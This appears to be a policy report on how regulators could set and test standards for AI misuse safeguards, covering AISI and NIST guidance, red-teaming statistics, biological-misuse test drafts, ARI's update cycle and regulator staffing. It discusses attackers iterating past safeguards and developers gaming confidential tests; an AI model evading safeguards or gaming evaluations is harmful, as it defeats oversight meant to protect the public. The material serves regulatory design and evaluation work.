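An examiner has little to check when a law requires "adequate" safeguards. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has this weakness, and the EU Code only partly fixes it. A public body that wants to judge adequacy has to define it in terms an examiner can test, and keep revising the test as models improve.

### Principles, performance targets and prescriptive rules

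The body can write a requirement in three forms.

- A principle states a goal and leaves the developer to decide how to reach it, as in "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure".
- A performance target states a measurable result, such as a minimum resistance to jailbreaks, and leaves the method to the developer.
- A prescriptive rule names the measure itself, such as a classifier that screens every answer.

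A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle, a maximum braking distance for new cars is a performance target, and a 70 mph speed limit is a rule. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) place requirements on a spectrum from abstract to specific. They group "performance-based regulation" with the more abstract approaches, but note that some scholars see real differences between them. The difference matters for safeguards because a target can specify the exact result while letting developers choose the method.

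A regulator can write a principle before anyone knows which safeguards work best. Developers, who usually know most about their own models, must then find a good method, and they have a reason to invent better ones. The wording also stays usable for longer. But a developer can't be sure in advance that it has complied, and the regulator has to judge each case separately, which costs more and can lead to arbitrary decisions.

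When a rule names a specific safeguard, a company knows what it must do, and an examiner can quickly check whether it has done it. But the quality of the rule is limited by what the regulator knew when drafting it. If the safeguard stops working, companies may keep it only because the law requires it, and they gain little from developing a better one.

To decide how specific a requirement should be, Schuett and colleagues would first ask how well people understand the risk and whether it is clear which behaviour would reduce it. They would also consider how much companies need legal certainty and how far companies' incentives differ from the public interest. A difference in incentives does not clearly favour either broad principles or specific rules, because a company with poor incentives may interpret a principle in its own favour but may also look for loopholes in a rule.

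They applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023. They concluded that requirements for preventing misuse should stay quite abstract, because the best techniques keep changing. Standards bodies should set objectives, such as a level of robustness to jailbreaking, rather than prescribe techniques. Reporting requirements can be more specific, because a regulator can already list the kinds of information it wants about a model. In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a standard for how developers report their tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A regulator could turn much of a reporting standard like this into rules without deciding how safe a model has to be.

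Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles under close supervision, and moving towards rules as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. The regulator began with detailed rules for power plants but shifted towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Early detailed rules are riskier for AI regulators, who start out knowing less than the industry, whereas nuclear officials started out knowing more because the military had developed the technology first.

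The recommendation depends on the assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is convincing for techniques, since an examiner can show that a classifier fails without knowing how to build a better one. It is less convincing for the level of protection, because an examiner can't decide that a safeguard is adequate without some idea of how much protection is enough, and that idea is close to a performance target. If the regulator doesn't write it down, examiners will apply it privately to one company at a time.

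### What AISI and NIST have already written

Public bodies in Britain and the United States have drafted much of the material for such a target, except the level itself.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer take five steps.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they are meant to stop, and what the developer is assuming.
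2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and others keep these protections effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work. This can include red-teaming, in which experts try to get past them, tests on fixed sets of requests, and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or review it.
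4. Plan regular reassessments, because people find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim, and share the reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

AISI also supplies a template of questions for developers to answer. A regulator could make the template compulsory with little rewriting, which would give its examiners comparable evidence from every company. The regulator would need separate requirements for preventing the theft of model weights, because the guidance does not cover it.

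The main gap is in the first step, where AISI suggests that developers derive the requirement from their own safety frameworks, commitments or usage policies. For example, a company that bans malicious cyberattacks in its usage policy would require its safeguards to prevent users from carrying them out. AISI doesn't specify how reliably the safeguards must do this or how skilled an attacker they must withstand, so a developer could follow all five steps and still have weak safeguards.

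The American guidance goes into more detail about tests. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that later became CAISI, wrote *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1. It is a second public draft, and NIST invited comments on it until 15 March 2025 in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft sets seven voluntary objectives, from identifying possible misuse before training to disclosing how the developer manages the risk. For each objective, it suggests practices and lists documents that would show whether a developer had followed them.

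Its advice on red-teaming is specific enough to help an examiner. The testers should be skilled and independent, have a clear goal and a measure of success, and know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. The developer should compare the testers' time and resources with those of real attackers. If the testers have less, the developer can compensate by giving them extra access or an easier task. It should also record who the testers were, what access they had and how long they worked. An examiner could use those records to judge whether the testing was serious.

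For chemical and biological risks, NIST describes uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. A study needs enough participants to rule out a worryingly large effect. Researchers should also examine the best performers, because a few very successful people could be dangerous even if the average participant improved only slightly.

NIST's draft guidance advises developers to consider a margin of safety, a gap between the risk they measure and the risk they will accept in the real world. The gap allows for attackers who keep learning after a model's release, and it should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or less certain. But NIST doesn't specify how large the gap should be, and each developer judges the remaining risk against its own tolerance. NIST also acknowledges that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist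 for testing whether they are adequate under real conditions.

### How the British nuclear regulator sets a benchmark

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) writes the criteria for judging safety, which AISI and NIST leave to the developer. A nuclear operator has a legal duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the cost of another would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The operator argues in a safety case that it has met this duty, and ONR's inspectors assess the case against the regulator's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities*.

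The principles guide inspectors and do not bind operators directly, so an operator can use an unusual design if it can justify it. But they include numerical targets, most of which have a basic safety level and a stricter basic safety objective. ONR expects a new facility to meet at least the level. Once a facility meets the objective, inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements, although the operator's legal duty continues. For the annual risk that accidents at a site kill any one person outside it, the level is 1 in 10,000 and the objective is 1 in a million.

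An AI regulator could copy this structure by publishing two levels of protection. It would normally reject safeguards that fell below the lower level, and its examiners would turn to other problems once a developer had passed the higher one. A developer between the two would have to show that further safeguards were not worth their cost. This requirement would catch a developer that left out a cheap safeguard, which the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks would not.

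The numbers themselves would be harder to copy. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of many accidents from decades of records on how often pumps, valves and other parts fail. The chance that an AI model's safeguards will fail is harder to estimate, because someone misusing the model searches for a way past them. ONR assesses protection against theft and sabotage under separate principles, and an AI regulator would also need to treat attacks differently from accidents.

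### One biological misuse requirement in three forms

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, compare them between models, or decide how to strengthen them as models become more capable. The drafts below show how a regulator might begin. Their numbers are placeholders, and a regulator would have to justify its own.

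| Form | Draft requirement | What the examiner checks |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A developer must ensure that releasing its model does not significantly increase the chance that a person with basic scientific training causes mass casualties with a biological agent. | The developer's argument and evidence |
| Performance target | Six testers approved by the regulator, each working for 200 hours with an ordinary customer's access, must obtain usable answers to no more than 2 of the regulator's 50 confidential questions. The safeguards must block no more than 1% of its legitimate biology questions. | The results of the two tests |
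| Prescriptive rule | A developer must screen every request and answer with a classifier separate from the model, have a trained person review flagged accounts within 24 hours, and give advanced virology help only to researchers whose identity and institution it has verified. | System design, logs and staff records |

The principle covers dangers that the regulator hasn't thought of, including new kinds of help that no existing test measures. A developer could support its case with an uplift study of the kind NIST describes. Disputes would likely be over the word "significantly". Unless the regulator published a benchmark like ONR's, examiners might disagree about whether to accept a 10% improvement in participants' success.

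The performance target settles that dispute in advance, but it depends heavily on the quality of its questions. Its second half, which tests whether a model answers harmless questions, is as necessary as the first, because a model that refused every question about biology would easily pass the first half but be useless to doctors, students and vaccine researchers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that scores models on refusing dangerous requests and permitting safe ones. GovAI likewise wants developers to report how often their safeguards block harmless requests and break down the results by category of biological risk.

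A single test per model could also be misleading, because a company may sell the same model through several products with different safeguards. GovAI therefore recommends assessing each major version that customers can use. It also recommends special access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science, with extra oversight wherever the company relaxes the model's restrictions. The draft target would therefore need a separate test of this special access that covers how the company vets and monitors the researchers.

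The prescriptive rule is the easiest to check but the hardest to justify. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, sorts safeguards by function. One group limits a model's capabilities, for example by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. The forum makes no claim about which combination of safeguards is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack. A regulator that prescribed a classifier, account reviews and identity checks would be showing more confidence in that combination than the industry's own specialists have. It might also require an expensive safeguard that a developer could replace with better training.

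Rules requiring developers to keep records of their red-teaming and report serious misuse are safer to write now, because they would remain useful even if the best safeguards changed. A sensible arrangement would put the principle in the statute and the target in regulations that officials can revise, alongside a few rules about records and reporting. Developers would know what result they had to achieve, and the regulator could still act on a danger that the target did not cover.

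### How many tests a target needs

The draft target counts how many questions skilled testers get answered. A regulator might prefer a simple failure rate and require, for example, that safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. It could use basic statistics to calculate how much testing that would take.

Suppose that each test is independent and that the safeguard fails with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

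(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. If 100 tests produce no failures, the examiner can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the examiner needs about 3,000 tests with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

The 95% figure means that a safeguard that misses the target would pass at most 5% of the time. But a safeguard only a little better than the target would usually not pass either. One that fails once in 2,000 requests has half the target rate of 1 in 1,000, yet it would complete 3,000 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. The regulator could make this fairer by running more tests and allowing a few failures. For example, two failures in about 6,300 tests also support a rate below 1 in 1,000.

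The tests also have to be independent. An examiner might produce 3,000 requests by rewording 100 questions 30 times each. If the versions of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the 3,000 requests provide little more information than 100 independent tests would, and the examiner can rule out only a failure rate above about 3%.

#### Why attackers are not random trials

Even 3,000 independent tests would show only how often the safeguard fails on requests like the ones in the test. A determined attacker learns from each refusal rather than choosing requests at random, looks for the rare requests that succeed, and can share them. Once somebody finds a reliable way around the safeguard, it may fail almost every time for everyone who knows the method, however low its average failure rate was in the test.

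A person can also overcome a low success rate by trying many times. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a person who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer might ban the account long before the thousandth attempt, but a test of separate requests doesn't measure whether it would.

The same statistics work much better for the other half of the target, which is how often the safeguard wrongly blocks legitimate requests. A large sample of ordinary requests from students and scientists gives a fair estimate of this rate because these users are not searching for the safeguard's mistakes.

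For attackers, a better measure is how much effort they need to get harmful requests answered. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could measure this. Specialists first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, and the developer plots how many each person succeeds with against the hours spent. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards it tested separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates the trend.

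The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how the result of a safeguard evaluation can inform a decision about release. The developer enters the result into a mathematical model, along with estimates of how dangerous the AI model's capabilities are and how attackers are likely to behave. The developer then compares the expected harm from this calculation with a limit set in advance. For example, if red-teamers needed weeks instead of the hours they had needed before, the developer would use the mathematical model to estimate how many real attackers the extra delay would discourage.

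This is more useful than a failure rate, because safeguards are partly meant to delay attackers. But the estimate depends on how closely the red team matches real attackers, and NIST warns that testers may lack their time, equipment or rare expertise. Six testers also can't represent the thousands of people who may try after release. A regulator could require a margin of safety, for instance that the safeguards withstand several times the effort it expects from an attacker. It would also have to set the limit on expected harm, which the example leaves unspecified.

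A result from before release will not stay valid for long, because more people will try to evade the safeguards and some will find new methods. In the example from AISI and its co-authors, a hypothetical developer therefore keeps estimating the risk after release, by testing continuously or rewarding people who report jailbreaks. If the estimate becomes unacceptable, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes how it offers the model. A regulator could write this into the target by requiring the developer to keep passing for as long as the model is on the market.

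### ARI's cycle for updating the standard

Tests after release keep the developer's safeguards up to date, but the standard itself also needs revision. ARI proposes a procedure for this in its blueprint for a US law. Developers would first file frameworks covering five subjects: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting beyond human control. For each subject, a developer would have to explain its tests and why they are sufficient, and state which results would trigger a response and when it would notify the government. The regulator could add subjects but not remove any.

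The regulator would then review the minimum standards on a fixed cycle, using four sources:

- developers' published commitments and research;
- technical analysis from CAISI;
- independent safety research;
- the combined findings of government examinations.

Developers would contribute evidence, but the regulator would decide what the standard requires. If one developer proved that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator could require equally strong protection from all of them in the next cycle, rather than simply averaging what companies already do. This gives a developer some reason to keep quiet about a better safeguard that would be expensive to run. But a company that already uses one might welcome a rule that makes its rivals spend as much.

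ARI would not let the standard fall below the previous cycle's level, to stop companies from weakening their promises. Better science could still justify relaxing a technical requirement, as long as the public's margin of safety did not shrink.

The blueprint doesn't set the length of the cycle, but the length matters a great deal. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizons of AI models on its mainly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. If that pace continued, delays would have the following effects.

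| Time before a requirement applies or changes | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days (the FRONTIER Act's deadline for its first regulations) | 1.6 | 3 times |
| 12 months (the longest gap between that act's reviews) | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times |

In the last row, 18 months divided by a doubling time of 3.6 months gives five doublings, and 2⁵ is 32. Officials who drafted a test for models that could handle one-hour tasks would, 18 months later, be applying it to models that could handle 32-hour tasks. A set of single questions might have been a reasonable test of the earlier models, but it would miss much of what a later model could do by planning and carrying out most of a week's work.

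A 32-fold increase in the time horizon over 18 months doesn't necessarily make models 32 times more dangerous. Skill in biology may grow faster or slower than skill in software, and some obstacles to making a weapon, such as obtaining materials and equipment, remain even if a model can work for longer. The trend could also slow, but a regulator can't safely assume that it will. Even at half the pace, the time horizon would become more than five times longer in 18 months.

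ARI's proposal would give the regulator some warning by having developers report confidentially on how far they had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change. An emergency order could deal with a sudden danger that the standard did not cover. The reports would show officials that a standard was becoming obsolete, but officials would still have to replace it.

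The regulator could avoid some revisions by tying the requirement to a measurement of the model's capability. GovAI recommends specifying in advance how safeguards must strengthen as a model gives more help with biology, even within the same capability tier. In the draft target, for example, the number of hours that safeguards must withstand could rise with the result of an uplift study. This works only while the study can still distinguish between capable models.

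### Obsolete tests, box-ticking and a floor that cannot fall

That condition is hard to meet for long. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the publicly described biological benchmarks developers most often report have all rapidly saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. Even the benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skills leave out many difficulties of real work, so it is unclear what a nearly perfect score implies about the risk. If a statute had required stronger safeguards for any model that scored highly on one of these benchmarks, almost every new model would now need them, whether or not it was dangerous.

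The usual way to keep requirements current is to leave details out of legislation. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the details of a requirement should be written by the bodies that can update it most easily, provided they have the expertise and the right incentives. Standards bodies often need agreement among many participants, so they are not always faster than regulators. For biological misuse, it may be best for the regulator to set the level of protection through formal rulemaking and let its technical staff replace test questions without a new consultation. Developers would have less notice of changes, but the test would be a poor one if they could study the questions for a year beforehand.

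Even a new test can become a box-ticking exercise. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. A developer could game a test less deliberately, if its engineers improved a classifier on the kinds of question they expected from the examiner and left it weak elsewhere. Keeping the questions confidential, replacing them often and letting testers improvise would all make this harder.

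The regulator could also keep the general principle in force beside the target, so that passing the test would not excuse a developer that knew its safeguards were weak. Companies would then have less legal certainty, since they could meet the target and still be in breach. One compromise is to presume that a company that passes has complied, unless the regulator can produce evidence of a serious weakness that the test missed. This would let companies rely on the result in ordinary cases.

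ARI's floor creates a different problem, because it could lock in a bad measure. Suppose the first standard required models to refuse 99% of a fixed set of dangerous questions. Researchers later find that this percentage does little to predict whether a determined person could get help over several weeks, and the regulator wants to measure how many hours red-teamers need to get past the safeguards instead. Nobody can convert a refusal rate into hours, so it would be unclear whether the new standard was weaker than the old one. A developer that did well on the old test could argue that the new one was arbitrary, while a campaign group could argue that dropping the 99% requirement unlawfully lowered the floor.

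ARI partly anticipates this by protecting the margin of safety while allowing technical standards to change. The margin is the right thing to protect, but the regulator would need to estimate it under both the old and new measures, and it wants to replace the old measure because it is a poor guide. The regulator could run both tests on the same models for one cycle before dropping the old one. Congress could also provide that changing a measure does not count as lowering the floor if the regulator publishes good reasons to expect at least as much protection.

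If minimum requirements can never be lowered, officials might set them too low at first. An unrealistic requirement would be hard to withdraw, so they might begin with whatever every company already does. They would have reason to worry, since RAND researchers thought the strictest level of model-weight security was unattainable for now. ARI says evidence of what is feasible should inform each standard without limiting it to current practice. That makes an impossible requirement less likely but does not rule it out.

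If officials could lower the standard freely, however, companies would press them to do so whenever a rival moved ahead or a new administration took office. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator lower a requirement only after publishing evidence that the requirement was unworkable or measured the wrong thing, and would let a court review the decision. ARI's main safeguard against a law that has gone wrong is that the whole scheme expires after nine years unless Congress renews it, but at the current pace of change, a poor measure would need correcting long before then.

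## Staffing and technical capacity

A regulator would need skilled staff to keep replacing its tests and to recheck safeguards after release. AISI has the strongest technical team of the three existing bodies, but it has never had to enforce a rule. The EU AI Office can enforce rules but has only about 40 people to oversee the most capable models. CAISI has no enforcement powers, and its budget would pay for even fewer people.

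| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 250 (September 2025) | About 33 (estimated from its budget) | More than 140, rising to about 165 |
| Staff for frontier models | More than 100 technical staff | Six technical teams | 36 to just over 40 |
| Funding | £66 million a year | About $15 million in fiscal year 2026 | €46.5 million (2025 figure) |
| Tests completed | More than 30 models by April 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | No formal evaluation announced by early December 2026 |

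The numbers of tests are not directly comparable, because AISI counts models and CAISI counts evaluations, and one model can go through several evaluations.

### Staff, budgets and compute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing in Britain's national research programmes. AISI can use these machines ahead of other users, but it does not have £1.5 billion to spend. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put AISI's total staff at about 250 in September 2025, of whom 90 were technical and the rest worked on policy, operations and strategy.

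NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI's new name in its title. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that the change follows a presidential order to use the term "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Many of the centre's documents still call it CAISI.

The best public analysis of CAISI's finances comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and a loan from a federal technology fund adds about $5 million. AISI has roughly six times as much. IFP estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 plus overheads, and budgets separately for contracts and compute. If CAISI divided its $15 million in the same proportions, it could afford about 33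 people and $1 million of compute, though its actual headcount may differ. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams as of April 2026, so with 33 people the average team would have only five or six members, even if nobody worked in management or support.

IFP estimated the cost of two larger versions of CAISI. A $26 million-a-year version could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. An $84 million version could do everything CAISI is tasked with in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By the same calculation, the $84 million version would have about 185 staff and nearly $6 million for compute. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, close to the cost of the smaller version.

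Obernolte, the congressman behind the FRONTIER Act, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He proposed that amount in a committee amendment but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. FedScoop reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the amendment.

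Even the $84 million IFP budgeted might be too little for a regulator. It covers bringing experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring models, and sharing findings with industry and other countries, but not inspecting or penalising companies.

The AI Office employs more people in total than CAISI could afford, but most of them work outside its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the unit. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in late July. It also reported that five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that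 the AI Office's resources did not match its future tasks.

The Commission is recruiting 40 more people on contracts, including technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Forkast's total of about 165 already includes them. Forkast points out that the mix will affect how the office works, because technologists can examine models while lawyers and paralegals are more likely to focus on documents. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a hiring plan that probably overlaps with this one and also covers running a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. Many of the recruits may therefore never work on frontier models.

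### Comparisons with other organisations

The Commission has planned a larger team to enforce the Digital Services Act. In an opinion article in European Business Review, Christoph writes that this team was due to reach 200 people and that the AI Office should have as many. Christoph adds that the Digital Services Act team could draw on years of experience in competition cases.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares the AI Office with METR, which had 30 staff at the time and works almost entirely on the risks of models that act on their own. The AI Office's safety unit is only slightly larger, but it also has to deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

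A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. That is more than 200 times CAISI's budget, though the developer spends most of that money on building models rather than making them safe.

Pour Demain concluded that the European AI Office's projected staff and budget were inadequate, and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the present safety unit has. Christoph reports the recommendation without the calculation behind it, but an independent estimate of the work can show whether 160 is plausible.

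### The skills each body has

A regulator has to write standards, test models, inspect companies and defend its decisions in court. These jobs require different people, and none of the three bodies can yet do all of them well.

NIST has the most experience writing technical standards. It has published advice on the statistics of AI evaluations and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift. But CAISI's task is to help industry develop voluntary standards, which need less legal precision than rules a company might challenge. AISI wrote the principles for evaluating safeguards but left the required level of protection to developers. The AI Office organised the drafting of the EU Code, but outside experts wrote it.

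AISI is probably the best at testing. It examines safeguards and models' ability to hack and to escape control, and it publishes its testing software, Inspect. CAISI has run joint tests with AISI and evaluated Chinese models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Outsiders may find it harder to judge CAISI's work on American models. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). The AI Office uses external evaluators as well as its own staff.

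Inspection means reading internal records, questioning engineers and checking that a promised safeguard is running. ARI says a regulator needs inspections as well as tests: it can learn from a test that a model has crossed a danger threshold and that the developer has done nothing about it, but it needs an inspection to find out that the developer never ran a test it had promised. ARI would give this work to a dedicated team, modelled on the Federal Reserve team that continuously supervises America's largest banks.

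Of the three bodies, only the AI Office has begun to use compulsory powers of this kind. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered copyright as well as security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A small staff can send such requests, but it needs specialists to judge the answers. Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* quotes a warning that enforcers need "some real experts, in order to understand what companies are telling them".

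The Commission is also much better prepared for litigation than AISI or CAISI. The AI Office employs lawyers and economists alongside its technologists, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, and the wider Commission regularly takes enforcement action against large technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU fined such companies billions of euros in the week before the AI Office's new powers took effect. AISI and CAISI issue no binding decisions, so they have had none to defend. If either became a regulator, it would need lawyers, and its testers would have to keep records that could withstand a challenge in court from a developer's experts.

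### How many examiners a regulator would need

The estimate below uses ARI's five risk domains: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. Every other input is an assumption, chosen to illustrate the size of the task.

- Six developers each release four major models or versions a year, making 24 releases.
- The regulator tests every release in all five domains, making 120 tests.
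- Each test takes three people four weeks, or 12 person-weeks. The tests therefore take 1,440 person-weeks in total.
- Once a year, the regulator inspects whether each developer is following its framework. This takes 10 person-weeks per domain, or 300 in total.
- Once a year, it also judges whether each framework is adequate. This takes four person-weeks per domain, or 120 in total.
- Each examiner can spend 30 weeks a year on this work, after leave, training and the upkeep of the tests.

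The total is 1,860 person-weeks, or 62 examiners working 30 weeks each. The number of examiners depends heavily on how often developers release models and how long each test takes.

| Releases per developer per year | Person-weeks per test | Total person-weeks | Examiners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1,140 | 38 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,860 | 62 |
| 8 | 12 | 3,300 | 110 |
| 4 | 24 | 3,300 | 110 |
| 8 | 24 | 6,180 | 206 |

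The AI Office's safety unit could barely handle two releases per developer each year, even if its staff did nothing else. AISI has enough technical staff for four releases, but more than half of them would have to leave their research to become examiners. CAISI could not handle even the lightest workload on its current budget.

Pour Demain's figure of 160 looks reasonable against this estimate. If the work required 110 examiners, the regulator would also need people to write standards, handle incidents, run the office and defend decisions in court. IFP allows one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which would add between 11 and 18 people, not counting lawyers. A regulator that tested only the most important releases could manage with far fewer than 160 people, while one that ran long tests on frequent releases would need more.

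These averages also depend on the work arriving evenly through the year. Testing one release in all five domains would occupy 15 people for four weeks. A team of 62 could test four releases at once, but a team of 40 could test only two. If a third developer planned to release a model in the same month, officials with the smaller team would have to delay the release, shorten the tests or let the model go on sale before testing was finished.

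The regulator could avoid some of this pressure. A minor update may not need new tests in every domain, especially if the developer has not changed the model's training or safeguards. The regulator could also examine the riskiest domains first. But it would need skilled people to decide which tests to skip, and a developer would have an incentive to describe a major release as a minor one.

### ARI's plan for sharing the work

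ARI believes the government can maintain deep expertise but probably cannot examine every developer in every domain as the industry grows. If the government eventually needs help from private auditors, ARI expects the problem to be "one of volume, not competence".

The estimate supports ARI's claim about volume. Going from four releases to eight would require 48 more examiners without making any single test harder. But volume and competence are hard to separate in a small specialist team. A unit of 36 people covering five domains has about seven in each, and a biologist cannot fill in for an expert on cyberattacks. Losing two or three people from one domain could leave the unit unable to judge a difficult case, however many staff it had elsewhere. ARI also assumes that Congress would provide dedicated funding and special hiring powers. CAISI does not have the money for the required team,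 so today it would be short of both people and specialist knowledge.

Under ARI's plan, private auditors would take on examinations in three phases.

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. In each domain, the government and one accredited auditor both examine the developer. The developer chooses the auditor.
3. Two auditors examine each domain. The developer chooses one, and the government assigns the other.

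A domain could move to private examination only after the regulator had certified, using fixed criteria, that enough qualified auditors existed. Biological misuse might therefore stay in phase one while cybersecurity, which has an established industry of private testers, moved to phase two. The auditors would check only whether a developer was following its framework, and the government would always judge whether the framework was adequate. The government would also carry out some examinations in every domain and phase to maintain its staff's skills and to compare the auditors' findings with its own.

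The staffing for each phase can be estimated from the earlier assumptions, with four releases a year. The estimate also requires assuming that all model testing counts as checking compliance, that supervising the auditors takes 300 person-weeks a year, and that the government keeps a fifth of the compliance examinations in phase three, a share ARI does not specify.

| Phase | Government examiners | Private examiners | Total |
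|---|---|---|---|
| One | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Two | 72 | 58 | 130 |
| Three | 37 | 93 | 130 |

Phase two would increase the government's workload, because officials would continue to examine every developer while also supervising the auditors. It would be valuable because the regulator could compare the auditors' findings with its own. If an auditor approved a safeguard that government testers could easily defeat, the regulator would find out before relying on that auditor. Only phase three would reduce the number of government examiners, by replacing each government examination with two private ones.

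The plan would therefore need about twice as many examiners overall. That is feasible if the government's hiring rules and budget are what limit capacity, because private firms can pay more and developers would pay the fees. It is a serious problem if there are too few qualified people, since private auditors might then recruit examiners the government needs to keep. CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* calls talent the main bottleneck, and Christoph describes independent evaluators who can assess frontier models as even scarcer than the AI Office's staff.

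ARI accepts that a strong market for auditors may never develop, and designed its plan so that the government could stay in phase one indefinitely. This makes the plan less risky than the FRONTIER Act, which depends on private assessors to judge adequacy. But Congress would have to fund a government team large enough for phase one, and then avoid cutting it if private auditors became available.

ARI would also change the auditors' legal liability over time. Auditors could have some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same domain, which might encourage firms to enter the market. They would lose that protection as their own work became the main check on a developer. In phase three, an auditor that missed an obvious weakness could be sued for negligence.

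### Can a regulator know enough?

Hiring more examiners would not solve the problem if developers always knew far more than the regulator. A company can study a model throughout its training, knows which experiments failed, and employs the people who designed its safeguards. Officials usually get access to a model late and see what the company chooses or is required to show them. IFP says that competition keeps much knowledge about frontier models secret, and that briefings for American policymakers are infrequent and tend to be high-level and sanitised. On this view, a public standard will either copy what developers already do or demand something that does not work.

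The argument is strongest for risks that arise inside a company, such as a model sabotaging research or helping to build its successor. It is weaker for weapons risks, because governments hold classified knowledge that developers lack. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for weapons risks with agencies that specialise in chemical, biological and nuclear threats. A regulator can also compare all the developers, while each company knows only its own unpublished work in detail. An examiner can show that a safeguard is weak by breaking it, even if the developer's engineers know far more about how it works.

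The regulator still needs people who can recognise a misleading answer. Governments have several ways to find them.

#### Better pay and faster hiring

IFP considers the ordinary federal pay limit too low for senior researchers and team leaders, but notes that NIST already has special authority to pay some scientists more. According to Transformer, the AI Office has greater difficulties, including low pay, slow recruitment and a citizenship requirement. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025.

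AISI's record suggests that these obstacles are not inevitable. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that the government had set up the institute to work like a start-up, free from much of the usual bureaucracy. That freedom, early funding of £100 million and the chance to test unreleased models probably helped, so higher salaries alone might not produce the same result elsewhere. Recruits from developers bring inside knowledge but may remain loyal to their former employers.

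#### Secondments

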